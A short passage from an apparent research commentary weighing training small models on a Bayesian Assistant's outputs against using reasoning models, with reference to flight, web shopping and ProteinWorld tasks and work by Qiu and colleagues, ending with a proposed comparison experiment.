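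The case for training is stronger in tasks like web shopping, where nobody can write down the likelihoods, and in tasks that need a quick answer. The models trained on the flight task replied in a few words, while the reasoning models in ProteinWorld wrote thousands of tokens. But the models that learned from the Bayesian Assistant had at most 9 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger or reasoning models would benefit. A useful next experiment would compare the accuracy and compute use of a small trained model and a reasoning model without this training that can use code, both on the web shopping task.
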